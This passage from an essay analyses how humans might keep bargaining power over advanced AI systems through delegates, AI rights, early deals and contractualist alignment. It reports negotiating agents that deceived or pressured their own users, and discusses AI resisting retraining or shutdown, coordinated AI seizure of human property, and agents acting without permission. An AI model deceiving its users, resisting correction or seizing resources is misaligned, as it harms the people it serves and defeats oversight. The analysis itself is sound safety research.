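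With three colours, groups of people achieved 59% of the greatest possible gain. Groups of agents based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did about as well, at 62%. The AI agents made more generous offers than people did, and other AI agents usually accepted them. Generous offers do little harm when everyone makes them, but a delegate that concedes easily could do badly against a tougher opponent. The experiment didn't test this, because people never played against AI agents.

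A later experiment with the same game, *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), gave 243 people three kinds of AI help. An advisor suggested moves, a coach commented on players' own ideas, and a delegate played for them. Only groups that could use the delegate gained significantly more than they would have without AI. Yet 44% of participants liked the advisor best, and only 19% preferred the delegate. The AI's proposals created more joint gain than people's own in all three versions, but people with an advisor or a coach often changed or ignored the AI's proposals.

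The participants did best when they left the decisions to the AI, which counts against the hope that delegates will give people a say. The game measures success in money, though, and people who value making their own decisions may be right to accept a lower score. The game also gives every player chips that the others want, so it can't show what a delegate could achieve for someone with nothing to trade.

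AI delegates may also reproduce differences between the people they represent. Qian and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Imas and colleagues in which people wrote instructions for AI agents that negotiated for them. The results varied more than when people negotiated in person, apparently because the instructions reflected differences between their writers.

#### Does it matter whether the user is there?

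*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 11,200 negotiations run with eight newer models. In some, each agent received a full description of what its user wanted and then negotiated alone. In others, one of the agents had to consult its user, played by another AI model, and get the user's approval for the final deal.

Agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average. A user who gave guidance only at the start produced about half of that gain. One who answered every question with a remark like "I'll leave it to you" produced none of it.

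But agents with a user also behaved worse. The share that made false statements to the other side, put baseless pressure on it or offered terms outside the rules rose from 2.6% to 5.5%. In 14.3% of games, the agent misinformed or pressured its own user. One agent promised its user a counteroffer, accepted the other side's proposal instead, and then blamed "the system". Such behaviour toward users didn't earn the agents more, and its rate ranged from 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5, so it is not inevitable in AI agents.

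The results might differ with real users instead of simulated ones. Still, a delegate that bargains alone may do less for its user even when it knows exactly what the user wants, and one that consults its user may mislead them. People whose delegates bargained with superhuman systems would probably be like the passive users, because they would have to approve deals they couldn't understand. Agents still misinformed or pressured passive users in 8.6% of games.

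#### When free bargaining leaves a harm in place

Even faithful and skilful delegates can fail. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models firms that replace workers with AI. A firm saves money on each task it automates, but the workers it lays off have less to spend, which reduces sales at every firm.

In one of their examples, with seven firms, automating a task saves a firm 0.7 of a wage and reduces customers' spending by 0.35 of a wage. The firm that automates loses only a seventh of that spending, or 0.05, and its rivals lose the rest. Each further task is harder to automate, so each firm stops at 65% of its tasks, although their combined profits would be highest at 35%. Owners and workers are both worse off at 65% than at 35%.

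Suppose each worker has an AI agent that bargains with her employer at no cost. The agent might win her severance pay, which would make automation less profitable and preserve some of her spending. But the other six firms bear most of the lost sales and take no part in the negotiation, so her employer would still automate too much.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect bargaining among the seven firms to fail, because each firm gains by automating more, no matter what the others do, and its rivals can't check how much it has automated. Making negotiation free doesn't remove either obstacle.

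Firms that could bind themselves, as we assume AI systems can, would agree on 35% automation. That level is best for the owners, and it reflects workers' incomes only because workers are customers. A planner who valued a dollar of workers' income at 25 cents of profit would stop at 17.5%, and one who valued it at 50 cents or more would allow no automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a tax of 30% of the wage on each automated task. This tax is also meant to produce 35% automation, which they chose as the benchmark that makes the weakest case for intervention.

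The workers gain from the firms' agreement, just as humans gain when AI systems stop free-riding, but the firms restrain themselves only until going further would reduce their profits. The workers' agents could win more if they had something to sell to all seven firms, such as the data that AI systems learn from. Some economists have proposed giving people property rights over that data.

### Rights for AI systems

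Under today's law, an AI system belongs to the company that developed it. If the company discovers that the system has goals it didn't intend, it will want to retrain the system or switch it off, and a system that foresees this has a reason to resist. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes the result as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does best by disabling the other, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither did.

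Suppose each side gets 10 if neither attacks. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 12 and the victim gets 0. If both attack, each gets 4. Each side then does better by attacking whatever the other does, since it gets 12 instead of 10 against a peaceful opponent and 4 instead of 0 against a hostile one.

Now suppose the two sides can trade, and that trade is worth another 20 to each over the years. Peace is then worth 30, while attacking a peaceful partner still brings only 12. To make such trade possible, Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which companies already have. An AI system might then give people a cure for a cancer in exchange for computing power. Courts could also punish AI systems that broke the law, because the systems would have something to lose.

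Humans and AI systems couldn't secure peace with a single contract not to destroy each other, because if one side broke it, the other would no longer exist to sue. Salib and Goldstein argue that giving AI systems a right not to be switched off wouldn't be enough either. Humans can't credibly promise to keep respecting that right as AI systems become more capable, and whatever one side gains from it, the other loses. Small trades avoid both problems because ordinary courts can enforce each one and both sides gain from it.

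Even with trade, attacking is the best response to an opponent who is about to attack, since it yields 4 instead of 0. Peace therefore requires each side to expect peace from the other.

Humans also need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that humans may have something to sell for much longer than many people expect, even if AI systems become better at everything. Suppose an AI system could spend an hour either repairing a solar panel or doing research worth 100 units to it. It would do better to pay a person 5 units for the repair, even if the person took all day. This is the principle of comparative advantage, and it doesn't guarantee a living wage. If the system can build a machine that does the repair for 1 unit, it won't pay a person more than that, and the person may need 3 units to live.

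Legal rights for AI systems make humans a party to many small agreements, though they don't make the systems care more about people. They also improve humans' fallback, as long as the same law protects the AI systems' property and human property.

#### Could the AI systems rewrite the law?

Trade is a weak restraint on AI systems that could take everything humans own. Suppose humans own property worth 1,000 units, and trade with them is worth 10 units a year to the systems. If the systems discount the future at 5% a year, all future trade is worth 200 units to them today, so they would gain more by seizing the property. Very patient systems, with a discount rate of 0.5%, would value the trade at 2,000 units and keep trading.

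Each AI system might also respect human property to protect its own. According to the blog RNWY, a writer named Assadi argues that if a group of AI systems robbed humans, each would have to wonder whether it might be next. Even a system that wanted only paperclips might find it safer to work, invest and buy paperclips than to join a revolution. *Against Coercion* (2026) similarly argues that secure rights would protect AI systems from one another as well as from humans.

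This fear wouldn't have to be strong. A system that would become 1% richer from the robbery would refuse if taking part raised its own chance of losing everything by more than about one percentage point. If humans owned only a billionth of all resources, an increase of one in a billion would be enough. So the less humans own, the easier it is to deter AI systems from taking it.

But perfectly coordinated systems would have no such fear. They could sign a binding agreement that protected every AI system's property but no human's. Slave owners in Britain's colonies similarly had little reason to think that they would be enslaved next. Humans' property might therefore be safer among AI systems that don't fully trust one another.

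Salib and Goldstein say that catastrophic conflict could still arise in many ways even with the rights they propose. Their proposal can be useful even if AI systems coordinate perfectly, because trade could still keep the peace during the years when humans and AI systems are closer to equal in power.

Some experts worry that giving AI systems rights would weaken humans' fallback by making it illegal to switch the systems off. That would depend on which rights the systems received. *Against Coercion* proposes giving each AI system inalienable ownership of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and of the computing power it needs to exist. People probably could not switch off such a system without its consent. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that the law could balance AI rights against safety and set out a procedure for shutting a system down. Shutting down a dangerous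 system would then be at least as safe and feasible as it is when AI systems have no rights.

### Deals made while humans still have power

AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and permission to operate. If the two sides can't agree, people can still refuse to build or run the next system. This gives humans a much better fallback than they would have once AI systems controlled most of the world's resources, so bargaining now may be wise.

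Suppose people can stop an AI system that would otherwise come to control 1,000,000 units. It promises them 100,000 of those units if they let it go ahead. Once it has the million, it could break the promise without penalty, because people could no longer stop it. If its weight on human welfare is 0.001 and it doesn't care about keeping its word, it will give people the 1,000 units it would have given without a promise.

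The AI system has reasons to distrust people too. Suppose a developer offers it 100 units of computing power next year if it admits today that its goals are not the ones the developer intended. Once it has admitted this, the developer could retrain it and keep the computing power. Salib and Goldstein point out that today's law would not enforce such a contract. The system may also suspect that the offer is a test. If it thinks it has a 10% chance of receiving the computing power, the offer is worth about 10 units to it.

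Developers could make their promises more believable by handing over the promised resources in advance, or by giving them to a trustee whom the developers can't overrule. The two sides could also trade 1 unit at a time, so that neither could cheat the other out of more than 1 unit. This works only while each side wants the next instalment, so it fails once the AI system no longer needs anything from people, which is when people most need it to keep its promises.

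Humans should therefore try to collect as much as they can before the balance of power shifts, in a form that will still be useful afterwards. Medicines and scientific knowledge qualify, because an AI system can't easily take them back. Ownership of land on Mars is less useful, since people would need someone to enforce it. The most valuable thing to ask for might be a permanent change to the AI system, such as one that stops it from breaking the agreement. Humans would need trustworthy tools or delegates to verify the change.

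If there were several AI systems, a rival might punish one that broke its promise to humans. But perfectly coordinated systems would agree to overlook the breach if enforcing the promise wasn't worth it to them, much as most of the governments that met in Berlin did little about Leopold's conduct in the Congo.

AI systems are more likely to keep a small promise to humans than a large one. If they came to own a billion galaxies, a thousand stars would be about 10⁻¹⁷ of the total. A system with only a slight preference for keeping promises might give humans the thousand stars it had promised, even though it would break a promise to give them a tenth of everything.

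An agreement can also specify what humans will receive. If a system had promised that people would govern a thousand stars by themselves, and cared about keeping that promise, it could not just store brain scans instead. Specifying the terms is an advantage over relying on a gift, even a larger one.

### AI systems that ask what people would accept

Instead of bargaining with AI systems, humans could try to build systems that want to treat them as bargainers. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) starts from contractualism, the view that we can work out how to act by asking what everyone affected would agree to under fair conditions.

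Ideally, everyone affected would negotiate with full information and unlimited time. That is rarely possible, so Levine and colleagues propose that an AI system should choose among substitutes that take less effort. It could simulate the negotiation using a model of what each person wants, work out what would happen if everyone followed a certain rule, or apply an existing rule on the assumption that people would have agreed to it. The choice is "resource-rational", meaning that the system weighs the effort each method takes against how close it is likely to get to the real agreement.

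They suggest measuring how good an agreement is by multiplying together what each party gains from it compared with no cooperation. If anyone gains nothing, the product is zero, so an AI system that maximised the product could not leave humans out. In the game with systems A and B, maximising the product would give humans 13.3 of the 40 extra units, as much as they would get with a veto.

The answer depends on what each party is assumed to have without cooperation. In that game, humans start with nothing. If they instead start with an entitlement to 20 of the 100 units, cooperation creates only 20 extra, and humans end up with 26.7. An AI system that imagined a fair negotiation but assumed that humans owned nothing would still produce a poor deal for them.

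The humans' share also depends on how the system counts the parties. If A, B and three people each counted as a party and split the 40 extra units equally, the people would get 24. But if every copy of an AI system also counted as a party, A could reduce the humans' share by copying itself.

#### What the tests found

Levine and colleagues tested whether language models could use these methods. In one set of 240 cases, an AI agent had to decide whether to break a rule, such as by opening a protected file without permission when its owner couldn't be reached. In the easy cases, breaking the rule would slightly benefit only the rule-breaker. In the hard cases, it would benefit everyone, including the person the rule was supposed to protect.

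The researchers gave four models different instructions. Models told to follow rules did well on the easy cases but often failed on the hard ones. Those told to imagine a negotiation were nearly perfect on both, but wrote the most text, which was the test's measure of effort. When the models could choose a method, they usually followed rules in the easy cases and more often imagined a negotiation in the hard ones. Letting them choose gave results between those of the other two instructions and helped the smallest model most.

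The near-perfect score shows only that the models could follow the method they were given. The researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, using the contractualist ideal, and then told the models to reason in the way that leads to those answers. The test didn't measure whether the models could predict what the owner of the file would really have accepted.

The hard cases also reward an AI agent for acting without permission when it believes the other person would agree. This may be sensible for a decision about a file, but a powerful AI system that reasoned the same way about moving everyone into simulations could do enormous damage if it was wrong. A decision about humanity's future would surely be new, involve many parties and need a definite agreement. Levine and colleagues say real bargaining becomes particularly important in such situations, and they mention citizens' assemblies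 as a way to do it.

#### A simulated seat

An AI system that looks for terms people would accept values more than just their survival or comfort, so it is less likely to be a paternalistic giver. In the model, it has a high β as well as some α.

But humans in a simulated negotiation can't refuse to sign. If the system misjudges what they want, they can complain, but the agreement takes effect anyway. They are also included only as long as the AI system chooses to include them. If its values changed, or if it found it could get more of something else by skipping the simulation, it could stop without anyone's permission.

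If only one of ten coordinated systems wanted to consult people, its preference would influence the group only in proportion to its bargaining power. The other nine might agree to run the simulation and use its result for a small part of what they did, as they might agree to any other project one member cared about.

### How the four compare

| Route | AI systems' valuations | Humans as a party | Humans' fallback | Where it breaks |
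|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegates | No change | Yes, through the delegate | No change | The delegate is unfaithful or owns too little |
| Rights for AI systems | No change | Yes, in small trades | Better while the law protects both sides | The AI systems rewrite the law together |
| Early deals | No change, unless the deal alters the systems | Yes, for now | Good now; later depends on what humans have secured | AI systems gain power and break their promises |
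| Values that include asking | Higher for terms people would accept | Only in simulation | No change | The AI systems stop wanting to ask |

Some of these routes would work better together. Suppose people used the power they have now to put 1,000 of the world's 1,000,000 units under the control of a faithful delegate, and ten coordinated AI systems later came to own the rest. If those systems put the same weight of 0.001 on human welfare, they would give humans nothing, because humans would already have the 1,000 units the systems wanted them to have.

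Humans would have the same total as in the original example, but they could spend all of it as they chose. If the 1,000 units had come as a gift from systems with a β of 0.01, humans would have controlled only 10 of them. Any further units the delegate secured would add to the total. But the delegate could keep its 1,000 units only if the ten systems respected its property or it was strong enough to stop them from taking it.
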